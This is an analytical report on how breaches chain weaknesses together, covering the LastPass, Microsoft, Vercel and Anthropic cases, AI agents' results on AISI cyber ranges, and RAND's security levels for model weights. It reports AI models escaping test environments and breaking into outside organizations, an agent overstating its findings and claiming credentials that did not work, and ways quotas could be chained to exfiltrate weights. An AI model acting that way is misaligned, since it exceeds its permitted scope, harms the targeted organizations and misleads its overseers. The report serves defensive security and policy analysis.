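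The test account gave the group no direct access to anyone's email, but the environment contained an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on an account or system without its password. The group took over this application, then created more applications and a user account to approve them. It used the old application to give the new ones a role that let them open mailboxes throughout the organization.

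Microsoft noticed the intrusion on January 12, about seven weeks after it began. In March it reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems, so the email theft had become one step in a longer attack.

The test application's access to corporate systems mattered at least as much as the missing MFA, which is the detail most people remember. Without that access, the group would have had a test account and nothing to read. Microsoft wrote that its current policies would require MFA if the same team set up such an environment today. It said less about why the application had so much access, or whether anyone had reviewed it.

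### Vercel, 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026 it announced that an attacker had reached some of its internal systems through Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used.

According to Context.ai, the employee had signed up with a work account and given the tool broad permissions in Vercel's Google Workspace, which runs the company's email and documents. Vercel's settings apparently allowed this. This gave Context.ai an OAuth token, which a program can use in place of a login. When an attacker broke into Context.ai, they probably took several users' tokens, including this employee's.

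The attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google account and moved from there into some of Vercel's environments. There, they could read customers' environment variables that were not marked as sensitive. Environment variables are settings that an application loads when it starts, and they often include passwords and keys for other services. Vercel stores variables marked as sensitive in a form that nobody can read back, and it found no evidence that the attacker had obtained any of those.

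An employee's MFA does little against this kind of theft. The employee passes the check when connecting the tool, and the token then lets the tool keep working without another check. Similarly, at LastPass, the trusted-device cookie replaced a check the engineer had already passed.

### Anthropic, 2026

Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, tested Anthropic's systems under an Anthropic program that lets outside researchers look for flaws if they follow its rules. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report in October 2026.

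According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Post's story, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems. They used flaws in third-party software that Anthropic and many other companies use for administration and sales. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

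Anthropic confirms that the researchers entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It adds that Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the vendors' products. Both accounts can be true if the 12 hours count only the agents' running time on the route that worked, not the earlier failed attempts.

In a statement quoted in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected products until their vendors confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and it found no sign that anyone else had used those flaws. The researchers saw some business contact details and basic account records, but they did not reach source code, model weights or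 customers' conversations with Claude.

This was therefore not a path to the weights, and no one has published evidence that the business systems led to one. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as good practice requires, so the test doesn't show how far a less restrained attacker could have gone.

The companies disagree about what the result means. Cathedral argues in its draft that the defenses around some of America's most sensitive technology lag seriously behind new methods of attack, and that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organizations. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the program's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a modest finding and Cathedral in a dramatic one, since Cathedral sells protection against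 such attacks to companies and government agencies.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation and judged that the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought that connecting outside applications to company systems creates risks for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. That seems a fair reading of the little that is public. Neither company has named the vendors or the flaws, so outsiders can't check which controls stood between the vendors' software and Anthropic's Slack messages.

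### What happened at each link

The table sorts the links by the definitions of failed and missing controls used earlier.

| Case | What the attacker gained | Control at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass | A developer's company laptop | Protection of company devices | Unknown |
| LastPass | Source code and the encrypted backup key | MFA on the developer's login | Worked as specified; the attacker relied on a completed login |
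| LastPass | An engineer's home computer | Restriction of work vaults to company devices | Missing |
| LastPass | The password to the work vault | Separation of work and personal accounts | Missing |
| LastPass | The other two keys | MFA on the vault | Apparently worked as specified; it accepted a trusted-device cookie |
| LastPass | The backups | Access key and encryption | Worked as specified; the attacker had the right keys |
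| Microsoft | A test account | MFA | Missing |
| Microsoft | An application with access to corporate systems | Limits on what test systems can reach | Missing or failed |
| Microsoft | Employees' email | Roles that control access to mailboxes | Worked as specified; the attacker had the right role |
| Vercel | A token for an employee's account | Context.ai's own security | Failed |
| Vercel | The employee's Google account | Company approval of outside applications | Missing; the settings let employees decide |
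| Vercel | Customers' readable settings | Protection of variables marked as sensitive | Worked as specified; it didn't cover the others |
| Anthropic | Nothing, in several days of attempts | Security of Anthropic's own software | Worked, by Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic | Entry to business systems | Security of the vendors' software | Failed |
| Anthropic | Transcripts, salary details and Slack messages | Permissions of the connected software | Not published |
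| Anthropic | Nothing further after that day | Monitoring | Worked at least in part |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. Vercel's settings worked as configured, and an auditor whose checklist didn't cover outside applications would have passed them. The row is marked "missing" because security guides commonly advise requiring administrator approval for such applications. Under a less demanding baseline, the entry would be classified as an open path through a working control.

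The ICO's two findings against LastPass are better supported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had advised in 2019 that staff should not be able to reach work passwords from a home vault, and warned in 2021 about letting people open company data in a browser on their own devices.

### How many chains consisted of sound controls

None of these four cases resembles Fernhill. Microsoft's attackers needed an account without MFA. LastPass had no rule to keep work vaults off home computers. The Vercel chain started with a break-in at a supplier, and Cathedral needed flaws in vendors' products.

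The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that in the LastPass, Microsoft and Vercel cases the attacker also had to get past at least one control that worked as specified. The attacker did this by presenting something the control was built to accept, such as a valid key or an approved role. Too little is public about the Anthropic case to say whether this happened there. In all three of the better-documented cases, a plain failure or a missing control provided all or part of the way in, and granted permissions determined how much the attacker could take.

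These problems need different fixes. If Microsoft had put MFA on the test account, that password spray would probably have failed. But the test application would still have had access to corporate systems, and an attacker who stole a session or token in the test environment could have used that access in the same way. Removing the application's access would have left the account's password easy to guess, but an attacker would have gained much less by guessing it.

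Four cases can't show how common either pattern is. They are included because someone published the details, and companies publish more when a regulator, a stock exchange or angry customers require it. Attacks stopped by sound controls mostly go unreported. The public knows about the failed attempts on Anthropic's own software only because Anthropic mentioned them while defending itself.

### The view that most breaches are failures of basics

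Many security professionals would conclude from the table that attack chaining is a distraction. An attacker needs every link, so the defender can fix whichever one is easiest. The fix is nearly always basic, such as turning on MFA, installing an update or removing an old account. It also blocks many chains at once, including ones nobody has thought of, and doesn't require a map of the network. A company that hasn't done these things has so many open paths that studying them one by one would waste its time.

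Large collections of breaches give this view considerable support. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 12,195 confirmed breaches, mostly from the year to October 2024. Among breaches not caused by employees' own errors or misuse, attackers got in with stolen credentials in 22 percent of cases and by exploiting software flaws in 20 percent, both old problems with known remedies. Organizations had fully repaired only about 54 percent of the flaws that Verizon tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, such as VPN servers, and the median repair took 32 days.

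Capable attackers also exploit ordinary weaknesses. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during security tests that were supposed to stay inside a fictional scenario. Anthropic said Claude had used "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Two of the three organizations had not noticed. IANS Research's *Anthropic’s AI Models Hacked Three Organizations During Testing* (2026) recommends putting ordinary security hygiene ahead of defenses designed for AI, because AI agents mainly speed up attacks on existing weaknesses.

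A common response is that basic controls were in place where auditors looked. Microsoft's current policy required MFA, but the test environment predated the workflows for applying it. LastPass protected its internal network with MFA, a VPN and company laptops, but these didn't cover the engineer's home computer. Such gaps are common. Verizon analyzed data collected by password-stealing malware and found that 46 percent of the infected machines with company logins were not managed by a company.

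A basic control can pass inspection even when some accounts lack it, and an attacker who tries enough accounts needs only one without it. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 accounts that should have MFA don't. An auditor who checks 25 accounts at random will find no exception 88 percent of the time (0.995²⁵). If all 50 are in a test environment missing from the auditor's list of accounts, the auditor will never find one.

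This reply is right about where the gaps were, but it proves less than people sometimes claim. No audit report on Microsoft's test environment or LastPass's vaults is public, so outsiders can't know what auditors examined. The ICO does mention that LastPass held a certificate under ISO 27001:2022, an international standard for managing information security, at some time between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024. That edition came out in October 2022, after the thefts, so LastPass could not yet have been certified under it when the attacker struck.

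The gap in Microsoft's MFA was also a gap in coverage. A thorough inspector could have found it by checking MFA on every account the company owned, without tracing an attack path. The remedy for that link is more testing of the ordinary kind.

The same is harder to say of the link that followed. Somebody had to know that an application in the test environment could reach corporate systems to see that the environment deserved the same care as the corporate one. LastPass had to know that an employee's home computer could open a vault with the keys to its backups. No company can treat every old account and every employee's household as critical, so a company trying to "do the basics everywhere" soon has to decide where they matter most, which depends on what an attacker can reach from each one.

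Verizon's percentages describe how attackers got in. Verizon counts a breach that began with a stolen password the same way whether the attacker found the data on the same machine or passed through five working controls to reach it. The figures are strong evidence that the first link is usually ordinary, but they are of little use for judging the rest of the chain.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. A company with unpatched servers and no MFA should fix those problems first, and it doesn't need an attack graph to know that. Tracing attack paths becomes more useful as a company gets better at the basics, because the remaining gaps tend to be in places its inventories and policies don't cover.

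### Hindsight

Each of these breaches looks foreseeable when its steps are told in order. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that this impression is unreliable. He gave people descriptions of historical events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely than those who didn't, and they were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

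Before a breach, the path an attacker will use is one of a great many. The program in the Swedish test found almost half a million paths and still missed most of the machines that the attackers took over. In July 2022, a defender at LastPass would have had to consider about 200 code repositories, every employee's devices and every outside program on those devices, so Plex would not have stood out.

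A critic can always name a missing control after a breach, so a fairer test is whether the organization could have recognized the gap at the time. The ICO applied a similar test to LastPass, judging the company by the official guidance in force during the period and citing archived copies from 2022 where the pages had since changed. It also admitted that its preferred measures might not have been enough. The developer in the first intrusion was already using a company laptop, and an attacker facing unlinked accounts could have waited for the engineer to type the other password.

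Microsoft's missing MFA passes this test easily, since the company required MFA on newer systems. Anthropic's case is less clear. A month before Cathedral's findings became public, an employee who resigned in September 2026 had publicly criticized the company for relying on conventional commercial software, among other things. But a security team couldn't tell from such a general warning which of its vendors' products to disconnect.

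LastPass had its best chance to stop the attacker after the first intrusion. By mid-August it knew that someone had taken the encrypted backup key, and it had a record of where the decryption key was kept. That narrowed the places an attacker might go from hundreds in July to four people's vaults. LastPass concluded that the backup key was safe because those vaults were separate from the code. It needed to ask what else was in the four vaults and which devices could open them, and it could have done so without guessing that Plex would be the way in.

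## How AI agents change the search for chains

In August 2022, LastPass had the records it needed to work out where its attacker would go next, but someone had to put them together. Attackers looking for a chain also have to put separate pieces of information together, and until recently they needed skilled people to do it.

### Why chaining took skilled labor

To build a chain, an attacker has to notice that exploiting one weakness makes it possible to exploit another. Vulnerability scanners don't find these connections because they list weaknesses one at a time. Attack graph programs find them only between weaknesses that their data and rules already describe. For other weaknesses, an attacker needed someone who knew both affected systems well enough to see the connection.

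Suppose a company has 400 minor weaknesses. That gives 400 × 399 = 159,600 ordered pairs in which the first weakness might lead to the second. At five minutes each, checking them all would take a person more than six working years, and that covers only chains of two. Experts skip most pairs as obviously unrelated, but they also miss links between systems they have never worked on, such as the one between Fernhill's file permissions and its storage credential.

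The cost of the labor needed to find chains protected many organizations. An attacker might see a 5 percent chance that some minor weaknesses lead to data worth $20,000, an expected gain of $1,000. If a specialist would need 20 hours at $150 an hour to find out, the attempt costs $3,000 and is not worth making. If software can do the work for $200, the attempt is worth making, even though the company's weaknesses have not changed.

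An AI agent can do much of the work of searching for attack chains. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses what to try next. It also knows something about most kinds of system, and its operator can run many copies at once. Early agents were poor at long attacks, partly because they lost track of what they had learned, as research cited by dos Santos found in 2024.

Small error rates also matter more in long chains. If an agent completes each step of a 32-step attack with probability *s* and can't recover from a failure, it completes the whole attack with probability *s*³². That is about 3 percent when *s* is 0.9, but 72 percent when *s* is 0.99. A model that improves slightly at individual steps can therefore go from rarely finishing the attack to usually finishing it.

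### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One, The Last Ones, simulates a small company with weak defenses. Its designers built in a 32-step attack path, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

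*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing power a model could use during the attack, with no observed plateau, so each doubling added about the same amount of progress. An attacker with an older model can therefore close some of the gap with newer models by paying for more computation.

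In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. No model AISI tested earlier had completed it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to get further with a larger token limit.

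Succeeding in three of ten attempts is enough for an attacker who can start again. If attempts are independent and failures alert no one, an attacker who makes three attempts has about a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7³). The range met the second condition because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems in front of that equipment.

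### Zero Energy

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted attack path. AISI spent five months on it with SpecterOps, the security company that develops BloodHound, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate domains for corporate systems, management and research. Its defenses include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic, and software that detects malicious activity on each machine.

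AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got through these defenses in every completed run. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and were told only to gain administrative control of the research domain. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours.

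| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Planted path | Yes, 32 steps | No |
| Full completions | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 finished runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
| Tokens | Up to 100 million per attempt | Median of 73.1 million for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Automated defenses | Little or none | Detection software on machines |
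| People responding to alerts | None | None |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. AISI has not published a figure for how long human attackers would need.

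The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which would happen only about 5 percent of the time if its true success rate were 78 percent, so the result wasn't luck. But all the runs were on one network that differed from a real company's. It was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well inside the simulation. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make the public versions of these models refuse many hacking requests.

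A setup mistake also helped the models. Zorz quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfigured router let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI plans to test the two stages separately, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

The router setting was a failed control by the definition used earlier, so Zero Energy is not a clean example of sound controls combining badly. The models also went beyond known techniques. AISI describes them as forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments, combining what they learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The result is better evidence that an expert design review can leave a path that an agent finds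 for less than $200. An attack graph built from published flaws might not have contained that path either.

Nobody knows whether the models would have gone unnoticed in a company with a security team. Being able to make many attempts with little effort helps an attacker only if those attempts don't attract attention. If each one has a 2 percent chance of alerting someone, an agent that makes 100 attempts stays hidden only 13 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). An agent that tries everything may therefore be easier to catch than a patient human, if someone is watching. But the models had no reason to avoid detection on the range, and an attacker could instruct them to do so. AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better setup, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve it.

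### Finding flaws and using them

Chaining depends more on using weaknesses than on finding new ones, because many of the useful ones are already known. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had discovered thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Anthropic gave the model to selected technology companies so they could fix such flaws in their own products before criminals had similar tools.

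A count of discoveries is hard to interpret without knowing what other tools would have found with the same effort. It also doesn't show whether the model can exploit the weaknesses it finds. AISI tested both abilities with challenges that require a model to find a weakness in a system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level challenges. No model had succeeded at that level before April 2025. But each challenge tests specific skills in isolation, so success doesn't show that a model can build a chain.

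Later models have improved on real products as well as simulated networks. The security company Irregular tests models on current software and hardware, giving them an objective but not planting a flaw for them to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of the easy tasks and 30 percent of the medium tasks, compared with 14 and 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium tasks, its success on Zero Energy doesn't mean that it can break any product an attacker chooses.

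### What attackers have done with agents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including reconnaissance, writing attack code, testing stolen credentials and sorting through data.

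People chose the targets and approved the riskiest transitions: from looking to attacking, from holding stolen credentials to using them on other systems, and from finding data to copying it out. They also had to check the agent's work, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. The 80 to 90 percent share therefore overstates how much of the skill had been automated, since the remaining decisions determined whether the operation progressed. But a few people could supervise attacks on many organizations at once, which a shortage of skilled labor had prevented.

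There is less public information about more recent attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers are using agent software designed for red teams, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC adds that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that the agents' tools can only do what a typical attacker could already do. This would be expected if the agents mainly replace labor. The NCSC's account also fits the incidents of summer 2026, when models from four developers reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the models used basic means such as exposed credentials in most of those cases.

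Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July case involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a model discovered new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's working network. Booz Allen sells cyber defense, and its report urges the US government to spend more on it, but the case suggests that abilities measured on cyber ranges can carry over to real systems.

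Restricting the most capable models delays attackers without stopping them. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the best closed ones. A later comparison found smaller gaps, but it covered progress only up to February 2026, and AISI warns that open models may not match later jumps.

Some security experts think the subject is overblown. Marcus Hutchins argues in *Machine Speed is a lie*, a post on his blog (MalwareTech, 2026), that attacks ran by themselves long before AI. The Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988, and Hutchins himself stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017. He thinks the defenses that stop even the fastest attacks are old and don't require AI.

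He is right about speed, and the NCSC's findings support him on basic defenses. But a worm repeats the chain its author built into it. WannaCry spread through one particular flaw, so a company that had repaired that flaw was safe from it. An agent can look for a different chain in each network, including one made of permissions that no update will remove. Old defenses such as limiting permissions still work against this, but the defender first has to find out which permissions matter.

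### Searching one's own systems

Defenders can use the same agents to look for paths before an attacker does. They have some advantages: they can give the agent their source code and settings, start it from any position, and let it run without trying to avoid detection. But their task is harder, because an attacker needs only one path.

The best measured result comes from AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for mistakes in a test copy of the institute's research platform. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, much like Fernhill's attacker after the phishing. The goal was to reach data that the researcher shouldn't be able to read.

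One model found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user take over other users' work and data without those users doing anything. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought it "unlikely to surface in routine review". The same mistake was present in the version of the platform that researchers used, and AISI has since fixed it.

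The results depended heavily on how the staff used the models. When they asked a model only to read the source code, it produced the most findings rated high or critical. Many turned out to be less serious or impossible to exploit, because another part of the system already dealt with the problem or because the engineers had deliberately accepted it. Sorting them out took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that the easiest method to set up became the most laborious. An agent that has to reach the data in the running system can't report a path that another control blocks. Agents working in the running system, both alone and with a security researcher approving each action, found the five-step chain.

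The exercise also tested monitoring identical to the real platform's. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. An organization that relies on the basic kind would get no warning from an agent's search, even a noisy one.

This is a single case study that an organization published about itself. AISI doesn't report how often each model found the chain or how a human team would have done in the same two weeks, and the number of remaining paths is unknown. The study does show that such a search can find a serious path in a platform run by people who study AI attacks. The project used less than £1,000 in tokens, so most organizations could afford to repeat it, though the engineers' time would cost them far more. They may also have no choice about whether agents search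 their systems, as Cathedral's did at Anthropic.

Defenders still have to close the paths they find, and that work hasn't become easier as quickly as the search has. Martin reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a server, whereas a company that lets an agent change its permissions without supervision may lock out its own staff.

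### Ratings that assumed scarce labor

Organizations usually decide what to fix using a rating that combines how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do. The likelihood depends partly on how much work the attack takes. Suppose a weakness exposes important data only when combined with four others, and a reviewer estimates a 1 percent chance per year that someone will find the combination. The weakness gets a minor rating and nobody fixes it. If agents raise that chance to 20 percent, the risk is twenty times as high, even though nothing in the organization has changed.

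In November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly attributed the danger to vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" that attackers can now find and exploit on a large scale, rather than to new kinds of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). After the Zero Energy results, the agency wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organization. It now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

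Some minor ratings are still correct. A weakness may be minor because it gives an attacker nothing useful or because another control reliably blocks the next step, and the extra labor AI agents provide changes neither. The ratings that need revisiting are those that assumed an attack was too complicated or tedious to attempt. If the record doesn't give the reason for a rating, someone has to work it out again.

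It makes more sense to rate a weakness by what an attacker can reach through it than to raise every minor rating. Raising them all would bury serious findings among harmless ones, as happened in AISI's source code analysis. At Fernhill, an auditor might have rated a credential in a settings file as minor because the file was behind a login. Once an agent has used that credential to get from a researcher's laptop to the weights, the finding deserves the same rating as theft of the weights. Fernhill can lower the rating if it then restricts uploads to its own cloud account and a repeated search finds no other way out, at least until the network changes or a more capable model is available to search it.

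## What RAND's security levels ask of layers around model weights

Fernhill can close only the attack paths that someone has found, but a company with valuable weights also needs protection against undiscovered ones. The benchmarks for RAND's higher security levels address this with layers that must work even when every other layer has failed, and with limits on how much data can leave the systems that store the weights. Most of the other measures came from a method that considers one kind of attack at a time.

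### How RAND built its levels

RAND began with 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories, including running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, wiretaps, break-ins, supply chain attacks and recruiting employees. RAND included a vector if there was evidence that attackers had used it, or if enough of the experts it interviewed judged it credible.

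The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each of the five attacker grades, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score covers a 20-point range in the chance that a single operation succeeds, from at most 20 percent for a 1 to more than 80 percent for a 5. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with only SL1 protections. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the published scores are a rough center of opinion, not a calculated average.

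A measure against an attack vector belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. The table applies this rule to three vectors that involve people.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Measures start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Getting the organization's own leaders to grant access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | SL3 |
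| Training an agent to get hired into a sensitive job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |

The rule treats a 1 percent chance and a 19 percent chance alike, since both score 1. RAND counts eight vectors that score 1 for criminal syndicates and weaker attackers but higher for states, so the rule adds no measures against these vectors to SL3. If a syndicate had an independent 10 percent chance of success with each of the eight, the chance that at least one would work is 57 percent (1 − 0.9⁸). If each chance were 1 percent, it would be 8 percent. We can't tell from the scores which is closer to the truth. The scores also assume a victim with much weaker protection than SL3, so SL3's other measures might stop some of these attacks.

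### What scoring one vector at a time leaves out

RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if the attacker needs other attacks to finish the theft. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count, but using the same flaw to get closer to the weights does. At Fernhill, phishing a researcher would count because the researcher's session leads to the service credential, but phishing a receptionist whose account has no relevant access would not.

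The experts therefore needed some idea of what comes after each step. They were also supposed to consider whether the attacker could carry out any earlier attacks that a vector depends on. So the scores partly account for chains, but only for a typical company, and they don't reflect details such as which settings file contains a credential.

The scores also don't show how well two vectors work together. Suppose two vectors each score 2 for a syndicate, a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. If they are independent, both succeed 4 to 16 percent of the time. If success with one guarantees success with the other, both could succeed as much as 40 percent of the time. RAND acknowledges that assessing vectors in isolation leaves out attackers' ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together".

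RAND meant expert judgment to make up for this. After assigning measures by score, it revised the benchmarks over several rounds of consultation. It also considered, without using a formula, how measures interact and where an organization needs several layers. This was a sensible way to use knowledge that scores don't capture, and the requirement for independent layers probably came more from this judgment than from the scores. But RAND doesn't list the attack chains its experts had in mind, so a company can't check whether they considered one like those it faces.

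The experts also disagreed most about the strongest attackers, who are best able to build unusual chains. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which contribute most to security.

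RAND says that its security level benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't compensate for a gap in another. A company with excellent software security could still lose its model weights to a bribed employee.

### Layers that have to hold alone

SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. The security team must believe that each layer would stay secure even if all the others were completely undermined. Reviewers test each layer separately, and if one fails, they consider the whole system's security to have failed, even if another layer would have stopped the attacker.

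Higher security levels call for more layers because stronger attackers have more ways to defeat a layer without warning. RAND expects attackers at SL3 to have an occasional zero-day or new technique, those at SL4 to have many, and those at SL5 to produce them at a high rate.

Testing for independence can find problems that a checklist misses. Suppose again that Fernhill encrypts its weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. A reviewer using a checklist would confirm that the storage system controls access, the weights are encrypted, and the keys are in a key management system. A reviewer testing for independence would assume that an attacker has compromised the storage system and consider everything the attacker would then have, including the nightly test program's credential. That credential also opens the key server, so the two layers in Fernhill's plans are effectively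 one.

Fernhill could give the program a second credential for the key server and store it only on the machine that runs the tests. An attacker with only the first credential, stolen from the settings file, could then no longer get the key. But the supplier's maintenance login gives control of that machine. An attacker who used it would have both credentials, so a reviewer has to repeat the test from each position an attacker might reach.

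RAND doesn't say which controls make up a layer, so a company can weaken the requirement by counting too many layers. The requirement is also a single line among dozens in each benchmark. A company that treats the benchmark as a checklist might count its VPN and its hardware keys as two layers, although a hijacked laptop session gets past both. The rule that one failure fails the system also gives a company a reason not to examine its layers too closely, because each layer it claims could fail the review.

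### Shared causes that nobody has noticed

The independence test assumes that a layer has been compromised but doesn't require anyone to ask how. Suppose Fernhill's storage system and key server run on machines with the same management chip, and the chip has an unreported flaw. A reviewer with full control of either system finds no way into the other. Both layers pass the test, even though an attacker who knows about the flaw can break into both.

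RAND's definition depends on what the security team believes, so it can't exclude a shared cause that the team hasn't noticed. Reviewers can reduce the problem by listing what could defeat each layer, such as a software flaw, a stolen administrator account or a dishonest supplier, and checking whether any of these would also defeat another layer. The work grows faster than the number of layers, since two layers make one pair to compare, four make six and eight make 28. Reviewers will still miss any shared cause they don't think to list, and as the earlier calculations showed, even a rare one can matter more than the number of layers.

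### Limits on outbound data

A limit on outbound data is useful against unknown paths because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got in. Both of Fernhill's paths end with a very large upload. If the system that holds the weights could send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, copying a one-terabyte model would take 285 years, whether the attacker had phished a researcher or stolen the supplier's login.

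RAND introduces such limits at SL3, where even authorized staff should not be able to copy the weights freely. It offers three ways to give them access:

- They can use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes text and returns the model's answer.
- They can run any code they like on a system that limits how much data comes out.
- They can work freely in an isolated room, with no network connection and no storage devices going in or out.

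An attacker can also chain calls to the reviewed functions. RAND describes code that returns a single weight from a requested position. One call reveals almost nothing, but a program that requests every position will eventually copy the whole model. RAND adds that much existing work fits none of the three options, because popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights.

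An output limit also covers code that nobody has reviewed. RAND's example is a server with one connection for input and another for output, with the output limited to 400 KB an hour. Over a year that comes to

400 KB × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 gigabytes (GB),

or 0.35 percent of a 1 TB model. RAND suggests keeping total output below about 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, so one such server is well within the limit. Three would slightly exceed it.

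The limit of 400 KB an hour is high enough for someone who only needs to read results. It works out to about 890 bits per second, and RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100. A researcher who wants to export detailed records of what happens inside the model would reach the limit much sooner.

### How small quotas add up to a full copy

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB of output a month, with a fixed maximum number of accounts, for example 50. It reasons that stealing a model through such quotas would take too long to be practical or useful. This is true of one account but not of all 50, which could together send out

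50 × 1 GB × 12 = 600 GB a year.

A thief could take a smaller, rounded version of the model instead of the full terabyte. If the model stores each weight in 16 bits, rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces the file to 1 TB × 4/16 = 250 GB, which the 50 accounts could send out in five months. RAND notes that rounded versions still perform decently and advises companies to assume that a thief would take one.

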